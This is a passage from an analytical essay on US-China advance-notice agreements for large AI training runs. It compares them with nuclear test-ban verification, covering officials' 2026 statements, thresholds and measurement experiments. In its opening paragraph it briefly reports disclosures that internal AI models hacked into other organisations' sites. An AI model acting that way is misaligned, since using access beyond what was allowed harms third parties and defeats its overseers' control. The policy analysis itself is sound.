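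The first of three main replies is that a model its makers can't control would endanger the leader too. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 that internal models had hacked into other organisations' sites. It suggests that Beijing worries most about an American company rushing out a model it can't control, because the resulting chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. That is an inference from the Party's interests, not something Chinese officials have said. The same fear could also have the opposite effect, since a government that thinks its rival is careless may want even more to win the race.

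Governments have a better reason to accept advance notice if they are unsure who leads and for how long. A government that might be behind next year has some use for a warning system. But after a few years of declarations, both sides would have a good idea of who was training the larger models, and the leader might then want to leave the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman argue that even people who want their country to stay ahead should prefer a deal that keeps it ahead for less money. But the other side would have to accept staying behind, and advance notice alone would save little money because both sides would keep building.

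### What officials said in 2026

American officials mostly talked as if they were in a race. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The same month, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent said of the two countries, "Our interests will not always coincide." The dialogue he described included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

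None of this rules out advance notice, which doesn't require a pause. Bessent also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to Daley's purpose. But he described an exchange of testing practices and a channel for incidents, not declarations of training runs.

The Chinese side sounded more open to rules, but with conditions. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a standard phrase that reveals little. According to the Center for American Progress, President Xi had used the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization to call for AI to remain under human control. Before the talks, a post from China's state broadcaster set two conditions for discussing rules. The two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological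 competition, and the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies.

Notice would meet the second condition fairly well, because the same duty would apply to laboratories in both countries. The first condition is harder to meet. A very large training run may be a security threat, but companies also use such runs to compete, and Beijing could object that Washington wanted to learn its rivals' plans. American companies might say the same about Beijing. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to file many of the notices, have endorsed their employees' July appeal for ways to pace AI development, but the appeal included no specific methods.

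### Preparing before governments are ready

Panda and McKeon's first advice from nuclear experience is to avoid worst-case thinking. They recognise that this is hard for governments, because the worse a possible outcome is, the harder it is to ignore. Washington, for example, never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. For training runs, a worst-case standard would require inspectors to find every hidden chip. A more useful standard would focus on the hidden runs that could matter, and if the threshold were high, missing small sites would be acceptable.

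They also advise settling definitions and mechanics, which they call "really annoying (and critical)". Suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP and a laboratory trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10²⁶, with a month's break between them. The total exceeds the threshold, although no single stage does, so the treaty has to specify whether this is one run or three. It also has to specify whether the compute used for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning counts towards the total, and whether a laboratory that decides halfway through to double a run must give notice again and wait.

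Panda and McKeon's third recommendation is to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They think politics was the main obstacle to nuclear agreements, while the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, says that agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came about "largely because of technology". The test-ban record supports Panda and McKeon. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The system detects tests well, but the treaty has never entered into force because several of the required states have not ratified it.

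Early work on verification can still save time once the politics change. Baker suggests building even an incomplete system in advance, so that engineers can fill the gaps when governments are willing. Daley thinks two decades is too long to wait for AI, and proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

The US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was much quicker. The United States had not ratified the 1974 treaty that capped the size of underground tests, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. To measure an explosion, the Americans favoured a cable buried close to it, which the shock wave crushes as it spreads, while the Soviets favoured distant seismographs. On 17 August Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet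 one near Semipalatinsk. In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that provided for both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December. For AI, each government could start by declaring one ordinary commercial training run and letting the other's engineers try to measure its size.
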